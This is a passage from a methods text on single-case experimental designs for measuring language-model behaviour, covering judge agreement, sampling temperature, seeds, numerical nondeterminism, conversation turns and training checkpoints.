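Some of the apparent variation comes from the judge. Larsen had both judges label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and they agreed on 89.1%. Agreement was this high partly because most responses were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

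The judges agreed much less about compliance. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 1,955 responses as compliant and Claude labelled 2,915, but only 1,417 responses received that label from both. An experimenter who used the first judge in phase A and the second in phase B would record a rise in compliance from 5.6% to 8.3% even if the responses in both phases were identical.

When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as judge noise, because the filter may also remove borderline responses that really varied, and it keeps any errors the judges share.

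Responses with identical text give a cleaner test of the judge's consistency. At T = 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text with all five seeds for 643 requests, and Claude labelled one of these sets inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 154 requests, and Claude labelled 9 of those sets inconsistently, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips at T = 0 came from the judge alone. Across all temperatures, Claude gave different labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen. Claude was running at its default temperature of 1.0, which Larsen thinks probably contributed to the inconsistency. Setting it to 0 would make the labels more repeatable, though not necessarily more accurate.

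Such errors also shrink an effect. If a judge misses a share m of the clarifying questions and wrongly reports one in a share f of the other completions, then

observed rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that m is 10% and f is 5% in the main invented example. The baseline appears as 22% instead of 20%, and phase B as 47.5% instead of 50%. The difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 25.5, which is the true difference multiplied by 1 − m − f. False alarms matter most when a low temperature has reduced the true rate to zero, because they then account for the entire 5% measured baseline.

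The calculation assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both phases. Larsen's results give a reason to check this, since the judge was about eight times as inconsistent on one model's text as on the other's. An intervention that changes the style of the completions could also change the error rates. The experimenter can estimate m and f separately for A and B by having a person label a random sample from each phase without knowing which phase each completion came from.

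### Larger models

All of Larsen's models are small by current standards, and he leaves open whether larger ones vary as much. He also used only five seeds per temperature and no adversarially written prompts.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on the size of the effect in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked models each multiple-choice question in MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, ten times at each of three temperatures. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine of the ten times. The table shows the share of questions with consistent answers for two small models and all three larger ones.

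| Model | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

Temperature also changed the level for some models. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1, average accuracy fell from 59% to 43% for Llama 3 8B but stayed at 80.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The larger models seem to have bigger score differences between their preferred answer and the others, so changing the temperature rarely changes the answer they give.

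The same may not hold for refusals. A model can answer a factual question consistently but vary in whether it agrees to reproduce a song lyric. Pinhanez and colleagues also caution that larger models are more likely to have seen the test questions in training, which could make their answers look more consistent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and their results may not carry over to the far more capable systems of late 2026.

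### Which temperature to use

For a decision about a product, the experimenter should use the product's own temperature. The sampling settings are part of what defines the case, so if a company's assistant runs at 1.0, a test near 0 is a test of a different case. Larsen recommends low temperatures for safety-critical applications. That is reasonable advice for running the application, but lowering the temperature only for the test would hide failures that users will encounter.

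Supporting a claim about the model in general requires testing at several temperatures, each with its own AB graph. Pooling data from different temperatures within a phase would combine different response rates into an average that describes none of the settings. If the effect has the same direction at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, the claim is fairly safe. If it appears only near 0, the intervention may have only slightly shifted the probabilities of two almost equally likely responses, enough to change which one ranks first.

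When the experimenter can test only one temperature and has no product to imitate, 1.0 is a sensible choice. It leaves the model's scores unscaled, and less likely responses can still appear. Many behaviours will show more scatter at this setting, but the experimenter can reduce it by collecting more completions.

Both phases need to use the same sampling temperature, because a change in temperature can change the rate without any intervention. With d fixed at −2, increasing the temperature from 0.3 to 1 raises the rate from 0.1% to 12%.

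### Models that no longer offer the choice

Many of the newest commercial models limit the experimenter's control over temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so experimenters cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. But a model may behave differently without reasoning, so an experimenter who turns reasoning off to control the temperature is studying a different case.

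Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of requests to these models, and some values return an error. Similar restrictions apply to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still lets developers set the temperature, since Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 say that text generated at a non-default setting may lack the company's watermark.

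Google's rules on temperature differ by model. The *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the default of 1.0, because lower values can cause looping or worse performance. For some newer Flash models, Google has deprecated the setting and requires developers to remove it. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom value.

A temperature setting that the service ignores is more dangerous than one that causes an error, because an experimenter could run the same test at 0.2 and 1.0, find the same rates and conclude that temperature has no effect on the behaviour. The experimenter can check for this first by sending a prompt with several plausible one-word answers, such as "Name a colour", many times at each setting. If the mix of answers is the same, the service may be ignoring the setting.

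Anyone with suitable hardware can choose the temperature of an open-weight model, as Larsen did. When the provider of a closed model fixes the temperature, an experimenter can still compare A and B at that setting, but cannot find out how much of the effect depends on it.

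## Seeds, repeated outputs and numerical variation

At any temperature above zero, the sampling software uses random numbers to choose each token. On many systems the experimenter can set the *seed* that determines those numbers. The calculations so far assume a new seed for every completion. If the experimenter reuses seeds, the points in a phase can become copies of one another, and a trivial difference between phases can look like a perfect effect.

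### What a seed fixes

A computer gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a fixed sequence of numbers. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain sampling with a line from 0 to 1, on which each possible token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the token whose stretch contains that number comes next. If the token that begins a clarifying question occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.4, a draw of 0.25 produces a question and a draw of 0.7 does not.

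Two runs with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed choose the same first token, as long as they calculate the same probabilities. Their contexts and the states of their random number generators still match after that token, so they choose the same second token too, and so on to the end of the completion.

Even with a fixed seed, the probabilities can change if the provider updates the model or if the arithmetic rounds differently. A seed also works only if both runs use the random numbers in the same order. Suppose the experimenter sets one seed at the start of a phase and lets all the requests draw from the same sequence. If one completion in B is a token longer than its counterpart in A, every later completion gets different random numbers. Seeding each completion separately is safer.

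### Three ways to assign seeds

Suppose the main invented experiment has ten points per phase, and each point summarises ten completions to each of the same ten prompts. The experimenter could number the seeds in any of these ways:

| Design | Seeds in A | Seeds in B |
|---|---|---|
| New seed for every completion | 1 to 1,000 | 1,001 to 2,000 |
| Same seeds at every point | 1 to 100, ten times over | 1 to 100, ten times over |
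| Seeds matched across phases | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |

With new seeds throughout, the baseline points scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, as before. Matched seeds produce the same scatter within each phase, but each point in phase A shares its random numbers with the point in the same position in phase B.

### When the points are copies

If the experimenter uses the same 100 seeds at every point and the server's arithmetic is repeatable, each point in phase A consists of the same 100 texts. If the first point is 21%, the other nine are also 21%. Phase A therefore has no variability or trend, and neither does phase B.

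NAP can then take only three values: 100% if the B rate is higher, 50% if the rates are equal and 0% if the B rate is lower. If the added sentence changed just one of the 100 completions from an answer into a question, every B point would be 22% instead of 21%, and NAP and PND would both be 100%.

Perfect separation between phases can occur even if the intervention has no effect on the rates. Suppose B repeats seeds 101 to 200, so that chance variation in the two phases is independent. If the true rate is 20% in both phases, the two sets of 100 completions would contain the same number of questions in about 8% of experiments. In about 46%, B would have more questions, and the graph would show every point in B above every point in A. With five independent points per phase, the chance of that result would be one in 252.

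Ten copies of a data point carry only as much information as one. With ten independent points, the standard error of the estimated baseline rate would be 1.1 percentage points, but with ten copies it stays at 3.5. An analyst who calculated the standard error from the scatter on the graph would get zero. This is the plainest form of pseudoreplication, because the copies are not new measurements.

The usual safeguards don't reveal chance effects that come from reusing seeds. If an ABAB design reuses its first 100 seeds, the second A and B phases exactly reproduce the first ones, so consistency looks ideal. The return to baseline shows that nobody replaced the model in the meantime, but it also repeats any chance effects of those seeds. The What Works Clearinghouse's exception for phases without variability would even allow the experimenter to stop after three points.

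A baseline that stays at exactly 21% for five points should make a reader suspect repeated seeds, because five independent points would all have the same rate in fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments. A flat line at 0% or 100% may be genuine. Comparing the output texts will show whether they are copies. If the experimenter uses new prompts for every point, repeated seeds do not produce copies, because the same random numbers are applied to different probabilities.

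### Matched seeds as common random numbers

Seeds are more useful when the experimenter uses the same set in each phase but a different seed for each point within a phase. Simulation researchers call this *common random numbers*. It works like pairing by prompt, except that the phases share random numbers as well as the difficulty of the request.

On the line from 0 to 1, suppose an intervention raises the probability of a clarifying question from 40% to 60%. A draw below 0.4 produces a question in both phases, and a draw above 0.6 produces an answer in both. Only the 20% of draws in between give different outcomes, and all of those favour B. With matched seeds, the difference between the two completions is therefore 1 with probability pB − pA and 0 otherwise, which gives

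variance with matched seeds = (pB − pA) × [1 − (pB − pA)],

variance with separate seeds = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB).

These variances determine how many fewer completions are needed for an equally precise estimate. The table shows this reduction for three hypothetical changes in the rate for one prompt.

| Rate in A → rate in B | Variance, separate seeds | Variance, matched seeds | Completions saved |
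|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 12% | 0.196 | 0.020 | 90% |
| 40% → 60% | 0.48 | 0.16 | 67% |
| 40% → 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 | none |

The last row is an incomplete request from the main invented example. The model always asks a question in phase B, so matched seeds have no random variation to cancel there.

These savings are an upper limit because they are for the case where one token decides the outcome. In longer completions, once the texts differ by a token, the same random numbers apply to different contexts.

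In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the saving remains in practice. They compared pairs of language models, giving both models the same prompt and the same random numbers. Their sampler adds a random amount to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, which gives the same probabilities as the line from 0 to 1. The models were three sizes of Llama and three compressed versions of the largest. Each model answered the multiple-choice questions in MMLU with a single letter, ten times per question with different seeds.

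One experiment compared the 1-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter models on the computer science questions and treated the difference over 1,000 samples as the true difference. Estimating it with an error of about 3.4 percentage points took 40% fewer samples with matched random numbers than with separate ones. The reduction reached 75% for the most similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. Matching the random numbers affects the precision of the estimate but not the expected difference in accuracy.

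Two phases that use the same model, with prompts that differ by one sentence, should behave like two similar models. This is an inference, because Corvelo Benz and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the model. The method also suits a one-letter answer better than a clarifying question, which the model can phrase in many ways. The experimenter can check the benefit by comparing the variance of the differences between matched points with the sum of the variances in phases A and B.

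### NAP and PND ignore the matching

Like shared prompts, matched seeds hardly raise NAP. Suppose each point summarises ten completions to the invented prompt whose rate rises from 40% to 60%. When two points have matched seeds, B is higher 89% of the time, equal 11% of the time and never lower. For any other pair, B is lower about 13% of the time. With ten points per phase, 10 of the 100 pairs are matched, so the expected NAP rises only from 81% to 83%. Matched seeds hardly raise PND either, because the highest A point usually has different seeds from a given B point.

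Calculating nonoverlap from the matched pairs alone would change what it measures. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of responses to 500 questions from Chatbot Arena. The models' win rates were generally lower with matched random numbers, probably in part because more pairs tied. The full 8-billion-parameter model ranked first with matched random numbers, but level with one of its compressed versions when the random numbers were separate. The researchers also constructed a case with three models in which matching changes the ranking by win rate even with unlimited samples.

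The simplest way to benefit from matched seeds is to report the average difference between matching points, with a standard error calculated from those differences. The report can also include NAP as a description of the graph.

### Why outputs differ at temperature 0

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, but identical requests can still produce different texts, as Larsen's flip rates suggest. Horace He explains the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

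Numerical variation begins with rounding. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 becomes 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The total of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. In a test by He, shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and adding them up each time produced 102 different totals.

A language model calculates its scores for possible next tokens from very long sums, which the processor divides into parts. To save time, a server handles several users' requests together, and the most efficient way to divide the sums depends on the number of requests. The additions may therefore happen in a different order when a request shares the processor with 31 others than when it runs alone, which changes the scores slightly. If the top two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their ranking.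 The new token becomes part of the context, so the rest of the completion may also differ.

He contrasts this with a common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. That order can change the results of some programs, but it normally doesn't affect the calculations a model uses to generate text. The server returns identical results when given exactly the same set of requests, so its output is unpredictable only to a user who cannot see the other requests.

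To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In a behavioural experiment, different texts can count as the same result. If the experiment recorded whether the model asked a clarifying question, a thousand biographies that differed only in such details would all be scored as zero.

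### How large the numerical variation is

The number format matters most. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits and covers a wider range. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps many more digits than either. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 server configurations. These combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and groups of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for two of the models.

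| Model and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME'24 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The largest figures come from AIME'24, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, where one changed answer moves accuracy by 3.3 points. The DeepSeek model also reasons at length before answering, so small errors have more chances to change a token. In BF16, the length of its response to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across configurations, compared with 211 for the Qwen model. In one example, the most likely token was "know" on one configuration (49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%) and "have" on another (46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%).

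Near-ties also account for the changed tokens that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) report in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* They ran a small Qwen model in FP16 on each text alone and then in a batch of 32, and compared its preferred next token at 32,640 positions. The token changed at 62 of them (0.19%). At all 62, the two highest scores had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions overall. Running each text alone a second time changed no tokens. In a comparison of number formats on the same model, 320 tokens changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32.

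Rounding also shifts token probabilities even when no token changes. For probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, Fu and colleagues found about as much variation at 0.2 as at 0.8. The amount was also similar across four models and several kinds of processor, including one from Huawei. The researchers infer that models differ in repeatability mainly because some have more probabilities near 0 or 1, or write shorter answers.

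The two-response formula shows why rates near the middle of the range are more sensitive. At a temperature of 1, a small shift in the score difference d changes the rate p by about p(1 − p) times the shift. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's comparison, the typical shift in BF16 was 0.084, enough to move a rate of 50% by about two percentage points but a rate of 99% by less than a tenth of a point.

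If rounding shifted the rate for a whole batch by two percentage points, the shift would be negligible beside the scatter of small batches. With 1,000 completions to one prompt, however, the standard deviation from sampling is only 1.6 points at a rate of 50%, so the same shift would matter. Rounding may therefore limit how far larger batches can reduce the scatter between data points.

### Why this variation cannot replace sampling

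If an experimenter sends the same prompts repeatedly at temperature 0, the remaining scatter gives little information about how often the model shows the behaviour. The experimenter could still treat this scatter as the model's natural variability, and the graph would show some variation rather than exact copies.

In the main invented example, an incomplete request with a 40% rate at temperature 1 has a d of about −0.4. At temperature 0, the model answers it straight away unless rounding shifts d by more than 0.4. In the BF16 comparison, 99.9% of the shifts were no larger than 0.375, so the baseline would almost always be zero. A request with a d of −0.01 has a rate of nearly 50% at temperature 1, and rounding could easily change its outcome at temperature 0. Its results at temperature 0 would therefore show a great deal of scatter, even though its rate at temperature 1 is fairly similar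 to the first request's.

The scatter also depends on the server's other users. If the experimenter collects phase A at night and phase B at midday, numerical variation may differ between the phases for reasons unrelated to the intervention. Points collected under the same load are not independent either. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, groups of 16, 32 and 64 requests gave exactly the same statistics, which suggests that the processor added numbers in the same order for all three. Repeating a request under those conditions would again produce copies.

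Prompt length can also affect this variation. In another of their tests, grouping requests changed the score gaps at more than half of the positions in texts of 256 tokens, but at none in texts of 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, the changes occurred in groups of 8 and 16 but not in groups of 32. The sentence added in phase B makes every prompt longer, so it could switch this variation on or off without affecting the behaviour. These lengths apply to one small model on one type of processor and will differ on other systems.

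Sampling variation comes from the probabilities the model assigns, so it reflects how the model behaves. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above 0, running the test several times and reporting the mean with error bars. They recommend temperature 0 only when the experimenter can do only one run, and then advise using FP32.

### Ways to make the server repeatable

An experimenter who runs an open-weight model can remove most or all of the numerical variation. The simplest option is to use FP32, which roughly doubles memory use and computing time. Yuan and colleagues also offer LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, so it needs less memory than full FP32.

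Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic routines so that they add numbers in the same order however many requests the server handles. With these routines, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds with the original routines, 55 seconds with the rewritten ones and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Other systems keep the fast arithmetic and recalculate only the tokens at risk of changing. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to make near-ties rarer by training the model to separate its two highest scores. This cut the number of changed tokens by 35%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Retraining would also be unsuitable for a single-case experiment, because a model with new weights is a new case.

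Without such measures, repeated seeds produce near-copies, which are harder to recognise than exact copies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared the tokens from one server with those that a trusted copy of the model would choose given the same seed and preceding text. More than 98% matched. If 2% of tokens differed independently, only about 13% of 100-token completions would be identical, although most would share a long opening. Data points built from such completions would vary slightly and look like real replications, even though they shared much of the same sampling randomness.

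Repeatability matters most when the experimenter matches seeds across phases, because rounding weakens the link that matching creates between them. An experimenter who uses a new seed for every completion rarely needs it.

### Seeds on commercial services

Software for running open-weight models usually accepts a seed. Karvonen and colleagues note that vLLM, a widely used example, includes the seed among its standard sampling settings, but they also allow for providers that cannot or will not offer one. According to Hydari and Iqbal, some commercial services accept a seed but may promise only "best-effort" repeatability, because the systems behind the service can change. Their source is a 2023 OpenAI document, which is weak evidence about the models the company sells in late 2026. The experimenter should look up the rules for the exact model and date of the study and report them.

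The experimenter can learn more from a short test than from a service's promise about seeds. The test is to request a short story 20 times with one seed and 20 times with different seeds. If the first 20 stories are identical and the others vary, the service uses the seed and repeats its arithmetic. If the first 20 diverge, but only after much longer shared openings than the others have, the service uses the seed but rounding differences change the output. If the two sets vary equally, the service probably ignores the seed. In that case, the experimenter can still use new completions for every point but cannot match the phases by seed.

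Repeated seeds are also useful for checking the equipment. Karvonen and colleagues could tell from about 300 tokens whether a server was running a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits. An experimenter whose server gives repeatable outputs can send the same few prompts with the same seeds before every phase. If the completions change, something other than the intervention has changed too. These completions belong in the experiment's log rather than on the graph.

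## Trend, order and the checkpoint as the data point

A slope on a single-case graph is meaningful only if the order of the points matters. For a pupil, the horizontal axis is time, and a rising baseline may mean that the pupil is already learning. For stateless calls to a model with fixed weights, the axis shows only the order in which the experimenter sent the requests, and the requests do not change the model. Order matters when the points are turns in a conversation, tests of a commercial service on different dates, or steps in training.

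### When the order is arbitrary

Suppose every point in the main invented experiment is a batch rate from new completions to the same ten prompts. If the intervention does nothing, every ordering of the points is equally likely. Statisticians call such data *exchangeable*, and with exchangeable data we can calculate exactly how often a striking pattern arises by chance.

If five A points and five B points are ranked from lowest to highest, there are 10! ÷ (5! × 5!) = 252 ways to choose which five ranks belong to B. Every B point lies above every A point in only one of them, so complete separation in the predicted direction has a probability of 1/252, or 0.4%. This holds for any batch size and baseline rate, except that ties make complete separation even rarer. If the experimenter would have accepted a change in either direction, the probability doubles to 2/252, or 0.8%.

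| Points in A and B | Possible arrangements | Chance of complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.4% |
| 6 and 5 | 462 | 0.2% |
| 10 and 10 | 184,756 | 0.0005% |

A trend within a phase can only come from chance or from a change in the *apparatus*, meaning everything around the model, such as the server, the judge and the recording software. Chance produces trends quite often. With six exchangeable baseline points and no ties, 2 of the 20 possible arrangements exceed the 85% NAP limit in the What Works Clearinghouse's baseline check, so a perfectly stable model would fail the check in 10% of experiments. With ten points, it would still fail in about 6%.

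Correcting for such a trend makes the analysis worse, because the baseline mean is a better forecast than a fitted line when nothing can make the rate drift. With 100 completions per point, the baseline points in the invented example have a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The mean of five baseline points forecasts the rate in phase B with a standard error of about 1.5 points. A line fitted to the same five points and extended to the middle of a five-point phase B has a standard error of about 5.7 points, because the effect of an error in the slope grows with distance from the baseline.

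Immediacy is also a stricter criterion here, because a sentence added to a stateless prompt has its full effect on the first completion, while a pupil may need several lessons before a reward scheme works. If the rate rises only from the third B point onwards, either the first two points were low by chance or something other than the sentence changed.

These arguments hold only if the requests are identical except for the intervention. The request changes every day if the system prompt contains today's date, and the calls are not stateless if a chat product stores notes about earlier conversations.

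### What withdrawal tests

A model with fixed weights cannot mature as a pupil does, and a stateless call carries nothing over from phase B. Once the experimenter deletes the sentence added in that phase, the rate must therefore return to baseline, apart from sampling variation, unless the apparatus has changed.

Withdrawal is therefore a check on the equipment. It is still worth doing, because an AB design offers little protection against an unannounced change to the model. If a provider updated the model once, at random, between two of ten consecutive points, there would be a one in nine chance that the update fell on the phase change. In an ABAB design, a single update could not make the rate rise, fall and rise again in step with the phases.

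Mixing the conditions is a better safeguard. Because nothing carries over from one point to the next, the experimenter can draw lots to decide which five of the ten points will include the sentence, much like single-case researchers' alternating treatments design. The draw guarantees that, if the sentence has no effect, complete separation in the predicted direction has a probability of at most 1/252, even if the provider replaces the model halfway through. If all the A points came first, that figure would depend on the assumption that the apparatus stayed the same.

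### Turns in a conversation

In a conversation, each request includes the earlier prompts and completions, so the model's earlier behaviour can influence its later behaviour, which is much closer to a pupil's situation. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) describes software for running behavioural experiments on language models with or without this shared history. Its one-trial-per-run design starts a new conversation for each item, while its multiple-trials-per-run design presents the items one after another in a single conversation, as a human participant would see them.

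They tested both for an effect seen in people, who are more likely to think an invented name is a woman's if it ends in a vowel sound (Corla) than if it ends in a consonant (Corlak). The models completed sentences such as "Although Pelcra was sick", and the researchers counted the feminine pronouns in the completions.

| Model | Many trials: vowel / consonant | Difference | One trial: vowel / consonant | Difference |
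|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% / 34% | 30 points | 68% / 8% | 60 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 38% / 11% | 27 points | 63% / 12% | 51 points |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42% / 21% | 21 points | 36% / 7% | 29 points |

The effect was larger in separate conversations for all three models. For GPT-3.5 it doubled, which would raise NAP for single completions from 65% ("weak") to 80% ("medium"). One possible reason is that a pronoun the model has just written makes the same pronoun more likely in the next sentence, whatever the name. But the instructions appeared only once, at the start, in the long conversations and with every item in the short ones, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from the earlier turns.

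Turns from one conversation are not exchangeable with turns from another. In an invented extreme case, a model settles on a habit at the first turn, asking a clarifying question at every turn in 20% of conversations and never asking in the other 80%. If phase A is one conversation and phase B another, every B point will exceed every A point in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of experiments, even if the intervention does nothing. That is about 40 times the 1/252 for independent points, and longer conversations don't reduce it. The independent unit is the conversation, so treating its turns as separate evidence is pseudoreplication. Duan and colleagues accordingly allowed for differences between conversations, as well as between items, in their statistical model for the long conversations.

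Withdrawal also regains its ordinary meaning, in that an intervention can keep having an effect after it stops. If the invitation to ask questions appears at turn six and the experimenter leaves it out from turn eleven, it remains in the transcript and the model may keep following it. If the rate of questions stayed high, that would show that the effect persists, much as a pupil keeps a skill after the lessons end. To return to baseline, the experimenter would have to delete the earlier turns.

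With a model, unlike a person, an experimenter can also save the transcript at turn five and continue it many times, with the sentence in half of the continuations and without it in the rest. All the continuations share the same past, so any systematic difference comes from the sentence. The result applies only to that transcript, and a broader claim requires several transcripts. The MacBehaviour software doesn't create such branches by itself, because it turns off multiple responses per request in long conversations.

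Some studies examine the change over turns itself. In Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, models played rock-paper-scissors and chose between two opponents, Sam and Alex. For the first 40 trials, choosing the weaker opponent gave a 70% chance of winning, and for the next 40 the opponents' odds were reversed. In some conditions the prompt also included a rule, such as a remark that Sam was not very good at the game. The study tested whether the models would switch opponents once the rule was no longer true.

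With a rule in the prompt, all four models were slow to respond to the reversal, which the researchers compare to the way people cling to instructions. The models varied widely in how slow they were. GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were the most rigid, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash adapted more readily. Letting the models reason at length before choosing had limited effects that differed between models.

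Order is essential here because a model can discover the reversal only from the results of earlier trials. A visual analyst should expect no immediate jump at trial 41, because the model has not yet seen any results under the new odds. The informative feature is the trend over the following trials, where a flat line is a finding about the model rather than a sign of a stable baseline.

In such a study, the experimenter could run many conversations and plot, for each trial, the share in which the model picked the better opponent. This gives a smooth curve with independent observations behind each point, but it can mislead about individual conversations. If every conversation switched abruptly, at different points between trials 45 and 65, the average would rise gradually and suggest slow learning even though none of the conversations showed it. The plot should therefore include a few individual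 conversations alongside the average.

### Calendar time on a commercial service

A provider can change the weights behind a model's name without announcing it. If this happens during an experiment, the case has changed, and the dates on the horizontal axis matter even for stateless calls. Sarkar notes that he requested models by name and could not verify which weights produced the responses. In his data, an unannounced revision would have looked like ordinary variation between repeated requests.

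Models can also become unavailable before a study is finished. Sarkar took his measurements between 30 May and 11 June 2026 and tried the same commercial service again on 17 August. Four of the eight models in his main comparison were gone, as were ten of the fifteen he had named anywhere in the study. An experimenter who had planned a second baseline for August would have had only an AB design for those four. Experimenters can reduce this risk by collecting all the phases within hours or days, which stateless calls allow. Saving every completion with its date also helps, because Sarkar could still check his analysis only by using the raw outputs he had kept.

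The recording software can also create a trend. Sarkar's program cut off any response that took longer than 60 seconds and logged it as a connection failure. He had concluded that two model families were inaccessible, but he withdrew that claim after finding that slow responses were a more likely cause. He could not confirm this because the models had since been retired.

A similar fault could affect the main invented example. A clarifying question is usually shorter than a full answer, so it arrives sooner. Suppose the server slows down in the afternoon and a quarter of the direct answers exceed the time limit. Out of 100 baseline requests, the experimenter would record 20 questions and 60 answers instead of 80. The measured rate of questions would rise from 20% to 25% although the model had not changed. Plotting the number of missing completions alongside the rate would reveal the problem.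 Mixing A and B requests at random would expose both conditions to the same slow periods.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints saved during training have a real order, because each checkpoint's weights are the previous checkpoint's weights plus the updates made in between. Most developers hope to see a trend across them.

This makes nonoverlap easy to misread. Suppose the rate of clarifying questions rises by two percentage points at every checkpoint in a training run, from 12% to 20% over five A checkpoints and from 22% to 30% over five B checkpoints. The developer changed the training data between the phases, but the change had no effect. NAP and PND are both 100%, and the level has risen by ten points. Yet extending the baseline trend predicts all five B values exactly, which shows that the trend continued unchanged across the phases. Correcting for baseline trend is therefore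 essential here, although it adds only noise when the weights are fixed.

Checkpoints in the two phases can also separate without a steady trend. Suppose the rate at each checkpoint equals the previous rate plus a random step that is equally likely to go up or down. A rate that has risen then tends to stay high for a while. With five checkpoints in each phase and no intervention, every B point would lie above every A point in more than 10% of runs, compared with 0.4% if the points were independent.

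Scores from real checkpoints probably fall somewhere between independence and this kind of wandering. Even moderate dependence reduces the information they provide. If the correlation between scores is 0.5 for neighbouring checkpoints and halves with each further step, 30 checkpoints give an estimate of the average about as precise as ten independent ones would.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI studied how much scores vary late in training, because developers often have to choose between training methods based on small differences. They trained 20 one-billion-parameter models. Ten differed only in their random starting weights, and ten only in the order of the training data. The researchers then tested the intermediate checkpoints on a range of benchmarks.

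A one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints. A developer who compared only one checkpoint before a change with one after it could easily miss a one-point improvement because of this variation.

Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's *noise* as the standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores divided by their mean. They compared this noise with the variation between complete runs, after averaging each run's last checkpoints to smooth out short-term fluctuations. Across benchmarks, noise correlated with the variation due to starting weights (R² = 0.82) and data order (R² = 0.86). It correlated more closely with fluctuations over the whole of a single run (R² = 0.95).

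Benchmarks whose scores vary more between checkpoints also tend to vary more when a developer trains the model again. This is useful because repeating a run takes a lot of computation. Training the 20 small models took about 23,000 hours of processor time, whereas using the final checkpoints of an existing run requires no extra training. But a high correlation across benchmarks doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equal in size, and 30 checkpoints still don't count as 30 runs. The benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics and programming, so they don't show whether the relationship holds for a behaviour such as asking questions.

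Heineman and colleagues assumed that scores were independent and normally distributed when they calculated how many checkpoints are needed to estimate noise, and they cited their training curves as support. They also drew smaller subsets from the last 30 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model. For most benchmarks, 20 checkpoints nearly always gave a standard deviation within 20% of the value for all 30. For MMLU, a general knowledge test, 20 checkpoints came that close only 54% of the time, and ten never did. A single checkpoint far from the other 29 would produce this pattern. One such outlier above the rest of a baseline could reduce PND to zero.

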